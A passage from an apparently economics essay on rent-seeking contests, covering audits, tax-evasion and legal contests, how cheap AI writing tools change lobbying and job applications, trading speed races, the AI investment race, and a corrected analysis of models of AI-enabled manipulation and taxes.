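This comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because firms may also spend resources to become the favoured one. The favoured firm wins 58 per cent of the time and its rival 42 per cent, so if the licence brings its holder a profit of 100, favoured status is worth 16. Two firms that competed for the status under Tullock's lottery would spend 8 between them. If the firms are alike, the ministry can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide which one to favour. If they are not, a firm might make itself expensive to check, for example by keeping obscure accounts. If a check on it cost 18 instead of 8,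 it would become the favoured firm. The model leaves this out because it treats the cost of a check as fixed.

The ministry must also be willing to carry out checks that never catch anyone. The threat of being checked makes everyone tell the truth, so each check only confirms what the ministry already believes, and a minister looking for savings would be tempted to cancel it.

### When the ministry can recover only part of the prize

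The ministry often learns the truth about the winner only after the firm has been running the service for a year. It can then cancel the licence, but the firm keeps what it has already earned, and a court may side with the firm. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study an awarder who always learns the winner's true value but can take back only a fraction c of the prize.

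Giving the licence to the firm that claims the highest value fails completely, because every firm ends up claiming the maximum and the ministry has to choose at random. This happens even though the ministry punishes every winner who lied. A weak firm that tells the truth has almost no chance of winning, while one that claims the maximum may win and keep part of the prize even after the punishment. Weak firms therefore exaggerate, and middling firms do the same because they would otherwise lose to them.

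To keep weak firms honest, the ministry must give them some chance of winning. A firm that lies gets the same chance as the strongest firm but keeps only 1 − c of the prize. The weakest firm therefore has reason to be honest only if its chance of winning is at least 1 − c times the strongest firm's. Suppose there are three firms, each firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the ministry can recover three quarters of the prize. Under the best rule, according to the paper's formulas, a firm that claims a value above 66.7 goes on a shortlist, and a firm that claims less goes on it with a probability of 7 per cent. The ministry draws the winner at random from the shortlist, or from all three firms if the list is empty.

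A strong firm then wins two times in three and a weak one once in six. If a weak firm lied, it would win two times in three but keep only a quarter of the prize. Its expected payoff would be a sixth of the prize, the same as if it told the truth, so it has no reason to lie. The winner is worth 66.7 on average.

Adding applicants beyond three would not raise this average. More applicants reduce a weak firm's chance of winning, so the ministry has to reduce a strong firm's chance in the same proportion. With free information, the average winner would be worth 75 with three firms and 91 with ten. With only two firms, the best rule accepts claims between 44.4 and 77.8 and gives the licence to the firm with the higher claim, settling ties by lot. This yields an average of 65.0.

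Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk compare these rules with the way some personnel departments throw away part of their applications at random. This is weak evidence, since a department with too many applications might do the same out of laziness. A ministry's power to punish limits how well it can choose. If it could recover only half of the prize, the best average would fall to 58.6, and if it could recover nothing, it would do no better than a coin toss.

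Both models assume that a check always reveals the truth. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) study people who report their own performance, such as an exam result or their earnings. They find that honest reports are much harder to secure when the checks are noisy. Noise is an even bigger problem when the people being checked can add to it.

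### When firms fight the audit

An auditor who looks for hidden spending may face someone who is working hard to keep it hidden. Bayer (2006), in *A contest with the taxman*, treats tax evasion as a contest of this kind and finds that higher tax rates cause more evasion and waste more resources. The taxpayer chooses how much effort E to put into concealment, and the authority, which sees only the tax return, chooses how much effort A to put into detection. In the version that Bayer and Sutter (2004), in *The excess burden of tax evasion*, took into the laboratory, the authority can prove evasion with probability

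A / (A + E)

This is Tullock's lottery again, with the unpaid tax and the fine as the prize. In the experiment, a taxpayer had an 80 per cent chance of earning 1,000 and otherwise earned nothing. Concealment cost 20 a unit and detection cost 40. With these numbers, an evader makes 2.5 units of effort for each unit the authority makes, so the authority catches 29 per cent of evaders. A higher tax rate or a heavier fine makes both sides raise their efforts in the same proportion, so they spend more on the contest but the percentage caught stays the same.

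This weakens the case for treating fines as a harmless transfer. The money only moves from one party to another, but a larger fine gives the taxpayer more reason to put effort into hiding evasion and the authority more reason to put effort into finding it. A high enough fine also helps offset this by deterring some taxpayers from evading, since an honest return doesn't need to be concealed.

Bayer and Sutter ran the contest with 240 students in Innsbruck, in fixed pairs over 20 rounds. The tax rate was 25 or 40 per cent, and a taxpayer who was caught paid the tax plus a surcharge of either 25 or 100 per cent of it. The last two columns give the resources that both sides used, as a share of income:

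| Tax rate | Surcharge | Taxpayers who evaded | Predicted waste | Observed waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 54% | 11% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 100% | 49% | 20% | 13.9% |
| 40% | 25% | 68% | 20% | 20.1% |
| 40% | 100% | 63% | 31% | 17.0% |

The higher tax rate clearly increased evasion and waste. The heavier fine had no significant effect on either, although the model predicted that it would raise waste by about as much as the higher tax. The model assumed that taxpayers would evade at every opportunity, but many were often honest, which Bayer and Sutter attribute more to scruples than to fear of risk. Those who evaded mostly spent more on concealment than the model predicted, much as people overspend in other contest experiments. The authorities also overspent, paying more for detection in all four versions than they recovered in taxes and fines, though only slightly more when both the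 tax and the fine were high.

The experiment concerned income tax, and people may feel less guilty about not declaring a lunch with an official than about not declaring income. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Bayer and Sutter describe a field experiment in Minnesota by Joel Slemrod and colleagues, in which some taxpayers received a letter warning that the state would examine their returns closely. Those with low and middle incomes then declared more tax, but those with high incomes declared less. Perhaps richer taxpayers treated the letter as the start of a dispute and hired advisers, which would fit the contest model, but the letter was vague and people could have read it in several ways.

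Better detection may not raise revenue either. Distefano and Reito (2025), in *Catch Laffer If You Can*, add a government that sets the tax rate before the contest begins. They find that when taxpayers choose to evade and the government sets the rate that brings in the most, its revenue net of audit costs does not depend on how efficient the audits are or how heavy the fine is. Better audits make evaders hide more, and the government has to lower the tax rate to compensate. They suggest this is one reason many countries spend so little on enforcement. For a tax on lobbying, it means the government cannot count on raising h just by hiring more auditors, because firms will look for better ways to hide.

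### When firms fight over the evidence

A check on merit can also turn into a contest if the ministry relies on the applicants for evidence, as it does at a public hearing. Courts work in much the same way. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, model a lawsuit in which the plaintiff's success depends on the defendant's true fault and each side's effort. They judge the outcome by its cost and by its justice, meaning how closely the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault. Both cost and justice depend on how strongly effort affects success compared with the truth.

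In a simple example that does not use their formula, the truth makes each unit of the better firm's effort count four times as much as its rival's. If both firms value the licence at 100, each spends 16 on the hearing, and the better firm wins 80 per cent of the time. An independent check with q at 0.6 would also pick the better firm 80 per cent of the time, but the firms would spend a total of 20 instead of 32. The ministry should therefore prefer its own investigation if it costs less than 12.

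The hearing does worse when the weaker firm has more to gain. If that firm values the licence at 200, perhaps because it plans to overcharge, it spends 44.4 against the better firm's 22.2. The better firm's chance of winning falls to 67 per cent, and the total cost rises to 66.7. In this case, making effort less decisive, with r at 0.5 instead of 1, would raise the better firm's chance to 74 per cent and cut the total cost to 28.9.

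Spending on evidence can sway even a court that wants to reach the right verdict. In *Persuasion as a Contest*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) derive contest rules from how such a court reasons. The court starts with an estimate of how likely the defendant is to be guilty, hears evidence that both sides have paid to collect, and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. This rule multiplies the old odds of guilt by the strength of the evidence to give the new odds.

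Suppose the strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two sides' spending, and the court convicts if guilt seems more likely than not. If the prosecution spends 30 and the defence 20, the evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, so the court convicts if it initially put the chance of guilt above 40 per cent. If the parties think every initial estimate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, the prosecution has a 60 per cent chance of winning, the same as in Tullock's lottery. If they knew the court's estimate, each could work out how much it had to spend to win, and the contest would become an all-pay auction. The luck in the lottery can therefore come from the parties' uncertainty about the court's bias, even if the court does nothing at random.

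This derivation gives Tullock's rule a better foundation for lobbying than the story about laboratories that draw ideas at random. Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contested Persuasion*, apply the same approach to lobbyists who try to persuade the head of an agency. But the derivation assumes that the audience takes the evidence at face value and ignores who paid for it. That may be a fair assumption for a jury, but an experienced official who knows that one firm has ten times the other's budget should discount the larger firm's evidence, and firms would then have less reason to spend.

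Contested evidence can sometimes do enough good to justify its cost. *Welfare-Improving Tax Disputes* (Hashimzade, 2026) considers ambiguous tax law. In 1991, for example, the makers of Jaffa Cakes persuaded a British tribunal that the products were cakes, which are free of value added tax, and not chocolate-covered biscuits, which are taxed. They argued, among other things, that Jaffa Cakes go hard when stale, as cakes do, whereas biscuits go soft.

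In Hashimzade's model, an investor divides money between an ordinary activity, taxed at 20 per cent, and a second activity, taxed at 10 per cent if it qualifies for a tax break and 50 per cent if it doesn't. The investor puts the right amount into each only if the expected tax rates are equal, which happens when the chance of qualifying is 75 per cent. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the expected rate on the second activity is 46 per cent, and the investor avoids it even though it would have been productive.

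Now let the investor and the tax authority argue the case in court. The judge gives some weight to the initial chance and the rest to the evidence, which works like a Tullock lottery in which the investor's spending counts 1.6 times as much as the authority's. The table solves one of Hashimzade's examples, in which the investor chooses investment and legal spending together. Profits are before tax, and the best possible total is 107.2:

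| Weight on the evidence | Chance of qualifying | Total profit | Legal costs | Profit less legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 101.1 | 0 | 101.1 |
| Half | 36% | 103.6 | 1.2 | 102.4 |
| All | 62% | 106.6 | 7.0 | 99.6 |

When the judge gives the evidence half the weight, the prospect of a dispute encourages the investor to put more money into the neglected activity, and the extra profit is about twice the legal costs. When the judge relies on evidence alone, investment improves further, but the two sides spend so much on the case that they would have been better off without a court. Disputes help only if they move the chance of qualifying towards 75 per cent. If it were already 75 per cent, the same court would lower it to between 62 and 75 per cent, and both sides would still pay legal costs.

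The gain also depends on a flaw in the law, which taxes the two activities at different rates. Taxing both at the same rate would bring total profit to 107.2 with no legal costs. Hashimzade describes the benefit of disputes as second-best, and takes the tax rates as given because the legislature sets them and the tax authority has to work with them.

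## What cheaper technology does to a contest

Legal research, evidence and written submissions have become cheaper to produce. A large language model, a program that writes text on request, can draft in a minute what might take a consultant a day. The same effort now uses fewer resources, but contestants may respond by making more effort, so the waste from rent-seeking may not fall. The effect on waste depends on whether the technology lowers the cost of effort or the cost of entry, and on who has it.

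Technology can also enlarge the prize, for example when equipment makes a licence more profitable. Or it can make the contest more decisive, for example when software compares submissions more closely. Either change raises both effort and resource cost.

### Cheaper effort for everyone

Suppose two firms compete for a licence worth 100 under Tullock's lottery. If a unit of effort costs c, each firm puts in 100/(4c) units, which is 25 when c is 1. If a new tool halves the cost for both firms, each puts in 50 units and still spends 25. Total effort doubles from 50 to 100, but the total resource cost stays at 50. Each firm still wins half the time and still expects to gain 25, because its extra effort only cancels out its rival's.

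The ministry now has twice as much to read. Suppose each unit of effort takes 0.2 of staff time to read. The reading cost rises from 10 to 20, and the total cost of the contest from 60 to 70. If reading a unit costs k, the total for a prize of V is

V/2 · (1 + k/c)

As c falls, the firms' total spending stays the same, but the ministry's reading costs grow without limit. When c is 0.1, the firms produce 500 units and the ministry spends 100 reading them, as much as the licence is worth.

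A ministry would stop reading everything long before that. It could buy its own reading tool. If k halves along with c, the reading cost returns to 10, although the firms write and the ministry reads twice as much as before. The ministry could also limit the length of submissions. With a limit of 25 units per firm and a unit cost of 0.5, both firms write up to the limit. They use 25 in resources and the ministry uses 10, so the total falls from 70 to 35. A limit does harm if the extra pages would have contained useful information, and firms may get round it by asking allies to send their own submissions.

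Cheaper effort can also start a contest where there was none. Under the rule that gives each firm a free credit towards winning, two firms with a credit of 25 units and a unit cost of 1 don't lobby at all. If the unit cost falls to 0.5, each makes 25 units of effort, at a combined cost of 25. A cheap writing tool could therefore increase the firms' own waste on matters nobody used to think worth lobbying over, such as obscure regulations.

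### When only one firm has the tool

Now suppose the tool cuts the first firm's unit cost from 1 to 0.25, while its rival's stays at 1. The first firm makes 64 units of effort and the rival 16, so total effort rises from 50 to 80. Each firm spends 16, so the resource cost falls from 50 to 32.

Effort rises because the first firm's money goes four times as far. The resource cost falls because the contest has become lopsided: the first firm wins 80 per cent of the time, so both firms have less reason to spend. With a reading cost of 0.2 a unit, the totals are:

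| Who has the tool | Total effort | Firms' resource cost | Reading cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 50 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| First firm only | 80 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Both firms | 200 | 50 | 40 | 90 |

The saving lasts only until the rival has the tool too. While the first firm alone has it, that firm expects to gain 64 and the rival expects to gain 4. Once both have it, each makes 100 units at a cost of 25 and expects to gain 25, as it did before the tool existed, but the ministry has four times as much to read.

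Each firm still has a reason to buy the tool, however, because it is worth 39 to a firm whose rival doesn't have it and 21 to a firm whose rival does. If the seller charges 20, both firms buy it, and each has an expected gain of 5 instead of 25. The seller collects 40, and both customers are worse off. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, makes the same point about contests fought with AI, that "the house always wins". If the tool costs little to supply, most of the 40 is a transfer to the seller, but the chance to collect it gives companies a reason to compete to build such tools.

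### Cheaper entry

A tool might instead make it cheaper to enter. Suppose entry is free apart from the feasibility study, and the cost of the study falls from 1 to 0.04:

| | Study costs 1 | Study costs 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that enter | 10 | 50 |
| Effort of each | 9 | 2 |
| Total effort | 90 | 98 |
| Total cost of studies | 10 | 2 |

The firms' total spending equals the value of the prize either way. But the ministry receives five times as many applications, each made with less than a quarter of the effort. If registering an application costs 0.5 and reading still costs 0.2 a unit, the ministry's costs rise from 23 to 44.6.

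A writing tool probably lowers the cost of both entry and effort. We should see more applicants, fewer resources spent on each application, and more material to read in total.

### Job applications written with language models

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short pieces of work with a written proposal and a price. The pay is only partly a rent, since someone has to do the job, but applicants compete for it in much the same way as firms compete for a licence. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 small programming jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They compared the period before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with the period after it:

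| Average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Words per application | 89 | 111 |
| Minutes spent on an application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Applications the employer considered | 12 | 17 |
| Share of applications from people never hired on the site | 12.5% | 20.7% |
| Winning price | $113 | $108 |

These changes fit all three predictions. Employers had received about 2,600 words per job and now received about 6,900. They read more, but far less than 2.7 times as much. Judging by their clicks, they considered a smaller share of the applications.

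The theory fits less well for total resources. Free entry should leave the total unchanged if the prize is the same, but multiplying applications per job by minutes per application gives about 43 minutes per job before language models and 68 after. Perhaps a minute checking a draft is less tiring than a minute writing one. The times are also incomplete, because Galdin and Silbert had no usable figure for about 40 per cent of the earlier applications and a quarter of the later ones. Comparing the two periods can't separate the effect of language models from other changes, such as growth in the number of freelancers.

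Employers also lost information. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job. Before ChatGPT, raising the score by one standard deviation (a typical difference between applicants) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. By the last four months of the data, the same increase was equivalent to a price cut of only $15. High scores also stopped predicting that a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. The time workers spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers can't see it.

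The tools helped weak writers most. If they had reduced the effort of writing by the same proportion for everyone, good applicants could have proved themselves by writing still better proposals, and the waste ratio would have stayed the same. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, revised November 2026) studied 5.8 million applications on the same site in 2023. In April of that year, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a proposal for them. Workers who had already tailored their proposals well (one standard deviation above average) improved only about half as much as the average worker with access.

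Because only some members had the button, this is also a test of one-sided adoption. Cui and colleagues compared 3,853 workers who had it with 14,395 who didn't, before and after its launch. Access clearly led to more closely tailored proposals. It also seems to have raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5 per cent, though this result depends heavily on assuming that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the button.

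That is a tiny advantage compared with the two-firm example, where the tool raised the first firm's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. But workers with the button sent 85 per cent of all applications, so they were mostly competing with each other, as the two firms do when both have the tool. They also used the button for fewer than one in five of their applications.

Employers soon adjusted. After the launch, the link between tailoring a proposal and getting a reply weakened by 52 per cent, and by more among employers who had hired on the site before. It weakened by 36 per cent even for proposals written without the button. People who still wrote each proposal by hand therefore lost part of the reward for doing so, although they neither used the technology nor read proposals written with it.

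Employers turned instead to workers' records on the site, and the link between reputation and replies grew 22 per cent stronger. This was bad for newcomers, who had no record and were sending a growing share of applications.

Effort still mattered when workers used the tool. Cui and colleagues found that those who spent longer editing its draft were more likely to get the job. Galdin and Silbert found that machine-written proposals scored lower for tailoring when workers spent longer on them. Both could be true if good editing improves a proposal in ways the score doesn't measure, such as by showing that the worker has thought about the job.

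To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals took no effort to write and revealed nothing. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages would fall by 5 per cent. But the combined gains of workers and employers would fall by only about 1 per cent, because workers would save the time they spent writing and less able workers tend to charge less. The loss would presumably be larger in jobs where a bad hire costs an employer more than one small programming task. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages in the five months after the button appeared.

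### Public comments and grant applications

Governments invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and cheap fake comments overwhelmed this process before language models existed. In 2017, the American communications regulator asked for views on its internet rules. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* describes how broadband companies arranged millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, while a 19-year-old student submitted millions in favour. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, and that the industry's campaign had paid about 50 cents for each comment it submitted. When so many comments are fake, officials can learn almost nothing about public opinion from the number they receive.

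Officials could at least recognise many of those comments as copies. A language model can make each comment different and specific, so someone has to read it to find out whether it matters. The essay cites a 2025 estimate that AI had helped write a fifth of public submissions to the US consumer finance bureau. The estimate doesn't measure how much of this use was harmful, since some of those people may have had a real grievance and needed help explaining it.

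The essay argues that AI could help ordinary people, who rarely have time to write the detailed comments that agencies take seriously, but that any advantage will probably be temporary. The advantage is also temporary in the lottery. The citizens' group with 10 to spend had a 32 per cent chance against a company that values winning at 100. If only the group gets a tool that cuts its unit cost to 0.25, its chance rises to 63 per cent. If the company gets the tool too, the group's chance falls back to 32 per cent. The group makes a lasting gain if the tool helps its volunteers more than it helps the company's professional writers.

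Research funders have begun to limit the number of applications directly. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher. Some researchers had submitted more than 40 in a single round, and the agency suspected that AI had written some of them. A limit per person stops one applicant from overwhelming reviewers, but thousands of people who would not otherwise have applied can still send one application each now that applying takes less effort.

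### The speed race in financial trading

Stock trading is an older example that has been measured unusually well. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers to trade at the old price briefly remain on others. Fast trading firms race to take those offers before whoever made them can cancel. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* describes firms paying for early access to price data and placing their computers next to the exchange's own. Prices would adjust almost as quickly if firms were a few millionths of a second slower, so most of the benefit of being slightly faster comes at someone else's expense.

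Ordinary trading records show only who won a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's record of every message, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could identify the losers too. For Britain's hundred largest companies, they found about one race per minute in each company's shares. A race typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of all trading.

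The average race is worth very little, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. Investors pay for this through slightly worse prices, equivalent to a tax of about 50 cents on every $10,000 traded. Ending the races would reduce the cost of liquidity, which is what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. The data are from 2015, so the total today could be quite different.

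The $5 billion is the prize, not what firms spend to win it. The fastest firm always wins, so the race resembles an all-pay auction, in which equal contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average. But six firms account for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. If some of them have a lasting advantage in speed, they may keep much of the prize.

Faster technology has not eliminated the prize for trading first. In a 2015 study, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim examined price gaps between two American investments that track the same share index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7, yet the profit from exploiting one barely changed. This matches the lottery model's prediction that when effort becomes cheaper for everyone, firms buy more speed and compete for the same money. An exchange could remove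 the prize by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and processing them together, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier would no longer matter.

### The race to build AI

The companies that build AI may be in a contest of their own. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reports in *Progress and peril* (2026) that the five largest cloud computing companies are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026. It suggests that this spending partly reflects a belief that only a few firms will dominate the market.

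*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper by Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), models AI investment as a contest over time in which firms invest to win one of a few dominant positions. A firm that builds more computing capacity attracts some new customers and takes others from its rivals. The firm benefits from both, but society benefits only from the new customers, so firms invest too much. Using company accounts and published deals, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in fewer new customers.

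A third of the investment is excessive on the first estimate, and two thirds on the second. The loss to society is smaller than the excess investment, because the extra computing capacity still has some use. For example, suppose an investment of I brings benefits worth 20√I. The best level is 100, which leaves a net benefit of 100. Investing 150, a third of which is excessive, reduces the net benefit to 95. Investing 300, two thirds of which is excessive, reduces it to 46.

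The example leaves out the risk of a crash, which may be the largest cost. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the rush to invest early, often with borrowed money, makes a crash more likely, and that a larger boom leads to a deeper crash. AI hardware has few other uses, so firms that had to sell it in a crash would get little for it. The companies also make circular deals with each other. For instance, a chip maker may buy a stake in an AI developer that has promised to buy its chips, so one company's failure could spread to others.

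The race is still very different from lobbying for a licence, because much of what the firms build is valuable. According to BIS, studies of particular tasks often find that AI saves 20 to 50 per cent of the time they take. Estimates for the whole economy are smaller, at less than 1 per cent of productivity growth, but BIS adds that the gains could be larger if AI automates the creation of knowledge.

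In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that the investment boom is consistent with 5 to 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030. Such calculations could overstate the benefits if firms are investing partly to take customers from each other. On Rungcharoenkitkul's main estimate, two thirds of the spending would be worthwhile even without a race, so it seems to be mainly productive investment, with a large element of rent-seeking.

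Revenue is also an imperfect guide to the value AI creates. When two firms each paid 20 for a tool to keep up with each other, the seller earned 40 and its customers gained nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the AI industry's revenue comes from such customers. That revenue is part of the prize AI companies are competing for, even though it isn't one of the benefits that would justify their investment.

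## A model of rent-seeking with generative AI, taxes and detection

Easily produced text also affects how far people can trust what they read. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, can help people check facts, but it can also surround them with convincing fakes. In *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) model both effects together and ask whether taxes and detection could control manipulation. Some of their conclusions don't follow from their equations, but the corrected model predicts that a small tax can determine whether trust recovers or collapses.

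### How the model works

The model describes a market or an online platform by its transparency S, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the share of information that is true and that people can verify. In each round, many agents choose how much effort R to put into manipulation, such as spreading false rumours about a company or planting misleading data in the material that AI systems learn from. Transparency then changes:

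next S = S + g − d · (average R)

Here g is the improvement AI brings each round by making facts easier to check, and d is the damage per unit of average effort. Zhang and Zhang also add random shocks that average to zero.

Manipulation pays more when S is low, because people find it harder to tell what is false. In the simplest version, an agent that faces a tax of t per unit of effort gains

bR(1 − S) − cR² − tR

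where b sets how well manipulation pays and c how quickly its cost rises. The agent adds effort until one more unit brings in only as much as it costs:

b(1 − S) − 2cR − t = 0

The paper also allows for an extra gain from new methods that AI makes possible, but leaves its form open.

Zhang and Zhang cite Tullock, but their agents don't compete for a single fixed prize, so the dissipation rate has no meaning in this model. One agent's effort doesn't immediately reduce anyone else's gain, as it would in Tullock's lottery, and in later rounds it helps other manipulators by lowering S. Because no agent benefits when the others cut back, the result that an expenditure tax can leave contestants no worse off doesn't carry over either. For example, with b = 1, c = 0.5 and S = 0.45, a tax of 0.1 lowers each agent's gain for the round from 0.15 to 0.10.

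### Why the tax doesn't lower effort in the steady state

In a steady state, transparency stays the same from round to round, so the improvement g must equal the damage dR. That gives

R = g/d

The tax does not appear in this formula, so if g is 0.1 and d is 0.2, steady-state effort is 0.5 at any tax rate. This contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that a higher tax lowers steady-state effort. The proof holds S fixed while the tax rises, which is right for a single round but not for a steady state, where S has to adjust.

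With b = 1 and c = 0.5, each agent's best effort is 1 − S − t, or zero if that is negative. For effort to equal 0.5, S must be 0.5 without a tax and 0.4 with a tax of 0.1. If the platform settled at these values, the tax would leave manipulation unchanged and make the platform less transparent.

Better checking would seem to backfire in the same way. If g rose from 0.1 to 0.12, steady-state effort would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and transparency would fall to 0.4. Zhang and Zhang instead expect that rent-seeking may decrease if AI mainly improves transparency.

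### A tipping point

These results arise because the platform never settles at the steady state unless it starts exactly there. If there is no tax and S is slightly below 0.5, the return to manipulation is slightly higher than at 0.5. Agents therefore put more effort into manipulation, which lowers S and raises the return further. If S starts slightly above 0.5, the return and effort fall instead, and S keeps rising. With these numbers, the distance from the steady state grows by 20 per cent each round.

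The steady state is therefore a tipping point, and the tax matters because it moves that point from 0.5 to 0.4. The table, worked here from the paper's equations without the random shocks, follows a platform that starts in between, at 0.45:

| Round | Transparency, no tax | Effort, no tax | Transparency, tax of 0.1 | Effort, tax of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
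| 10 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tax initially cuts effort by only 0.1, but that brings it below 0.5, the level at which damage and improvement balance. A tax can therefore lower effort in the long run, as Zhang and Zhang say, though not by moving the platform to a steady state with less manipulation. Better checking works the same way, since a higher g makes recovery possible from a lower starting point.

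In this version of the model, the tax needed depends on when the government acts. The government could remove the tax after four rounds, when S has passed 0.5, and the platform would go on recovering unless a shock pushed it back. But if the government waits until transparency has fallen to zero, a tax of 0.1 would be too small, because agents would still make 0.9 units of effort. Only a tax above 0.5 would bring effort below the balance point.

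The argument in the paper's appendix that the steady state is stable relies on each agent having a single best level of effort, which is true but not sufficient. Stability also requires effort to rise with transparency, so that a platform attracts more manipulation as it becomes more trustworthy. The extra gain from AI-enabled methods could make effort rise in this way if it grew fast enough with S to outweigh the 1 − S term, but not so fast that effort overshot.

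Some kinds of deception, such as a forged expert report, are plausibly worth more where readers believe most of what they see. Suppose each unit of manipulation brings in S instead of 1 − S, so that an agent's best effort is S − t. The steady state is then stable, and a tax of 0.1 raises transparency from 0.5 to 0.6. Effort still ends up at 0.5, because the tax first discourages manipulation and the resulting trust then makes it more profitable. Whether a real platform has a tipping point therefore depends on whether fakes do best among trusting readers or confused ones, and the paper has no evidence on this.

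### What the simulation found

Zhang and Zhang also simulated a social media platform where 100 agents post fake content over 100 rounds. An agent pays a tax on what it posts and, if caught, a fine. It also loses reputation, which makes its later fakes less profitable and easier to detect. The agents learn what to do by trial and error or by searching for small improvements. The planned settings were:

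| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Tax per unit of fake content | 0, 0.1 or 0.3 |
| Basic chance of detection | 20%, 50% or 80% |
| Fine per unit, if caught | 2 or 5 |
| Share of true content wrongly flagged | 1%, 5% or 10% |

Average effort started near 1 and fell almost to zero between rounds 15 and 20, while transparency rose to nearly 1. (Transparency starts at about 0.3 in the main text but at 0.5 in the appendix.) Steady-state effort would be g/d, which is zero only if AI doesn't improve checking at all. The fall almost to zero looks much more like a platform that has passed a tipping point and recovered as far as it can.

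The tax probably contributed little to this result. The expected fine ranges from 0.4 to 4 per unit, so even the lowest fine is above the highest tax. In the worked example, an expected fine of 0.4 would move the tipping point from 0.5 to 0.1, and the platform would recover from either starting value without any tax. With a tax of 0.1 and no detection, a platform that started at 0.3 would not recover.

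The paper describes its results as robust because they barely changed under different weights on the social cost of manipulation and the cost of low transparency. But neither weight enters the agents' payoffs, so varying them could not have changed what the agents did. A more informative test would vary the tax while holding detection fixed, or start the platform at different levels of transparency.

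Detection also harms honest users. Suppose 1 per cent of posts are fake after the recovery, and the platform catches half of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of true posts. It then flags about ten true posts for every fake it catches. A platform would do better to relax its checks as trust recovers, as long as it could tighten them again quickly.

Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they simplify how agents behave and what AI does, and that they had no large dataset on AI-enabled rent-seeking to set the parameters or test the predictions. So the model can show how a tax might work, but not how large it should be.

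### A wider model of information pollution

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025), by the same two authors, adds readers and the platform that decides what they see. It assumes that AI can replace skilled labour in making low-quality content but mostly assists skilled labour in making high-quality content. Cheaper AI therefore helps producers of low-quality content more. With the paper's baseline numbers, halving the cost of AI would cut the cost of low-quality content by 46 per cent and the cost of high-quality content by 16 per cent.

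The paper identifies three reasons why such a market produces too much bad content, and proposes a remedy for each:

| What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Producers ignore the harm their content does to readers and to trust in general | A tax on low-quality content |
| Readers check too little, because much of the benefit of checking goes to others | Provenance standards, which require a record of where content came from |
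| The platform promotes bad content because it holds people's attention | A legal duty to give weight to users' welfare |

According to the paper, these remedies together can produce the best possible outcome if technology does not change and the government has all the relevant information. Combining them is sensible because, with only a tax on producers, platforms could still promote the remaining bad content and readers would still check too little.

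The paper's simulation gives this argument only weak support:

| Policy | Welfare | Share of attention on low-quality content | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.05 | 77.4% | 0.312 |
| Substitute for a tax | 78.68 | 66.3% | 0.323 |
| Cheaper checking for readers | 79.29 | 61.2% | 0.236 |
| Technical intervention | 79.34 | 59.6% | 0.277 |
| Joint policy | 79.82 | 75.3% | 0.272 |

The joint policy produces the highest welfare, 2.3 per cent above the baseline. But it hardly reduces attention to bad content, and it leaves trust lower than with no policy. If it combines the tax with cheaper checking, its gain of 1.77 is slightly less than the sum of their separate gains, 0.63 and 1.24, so the policies don't seem to reinforce each other.

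The simulated tax is an increase in the platform's share of advertising revenue, so it reduces what producers earn from good content as well as bad. A real tax on bad content would require someone to decide which content was low-quality, and that decision would attract lobbying too.

Because a fixed tax would soon be out of date, the paper proposes a rule that raises the tax whenever an index of pollution is above target. If the platform has a tipping point, its recovery can depend on how fast the tax rises. In the earlier example, transparency starts at 0.45 with no tax. If the government adds 0.02 to the tax each round, transparency falls to about 0.42 and then recovers. If it adds only 0.005, transparency reaches zero by round 16.

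### Taxing the use of AI

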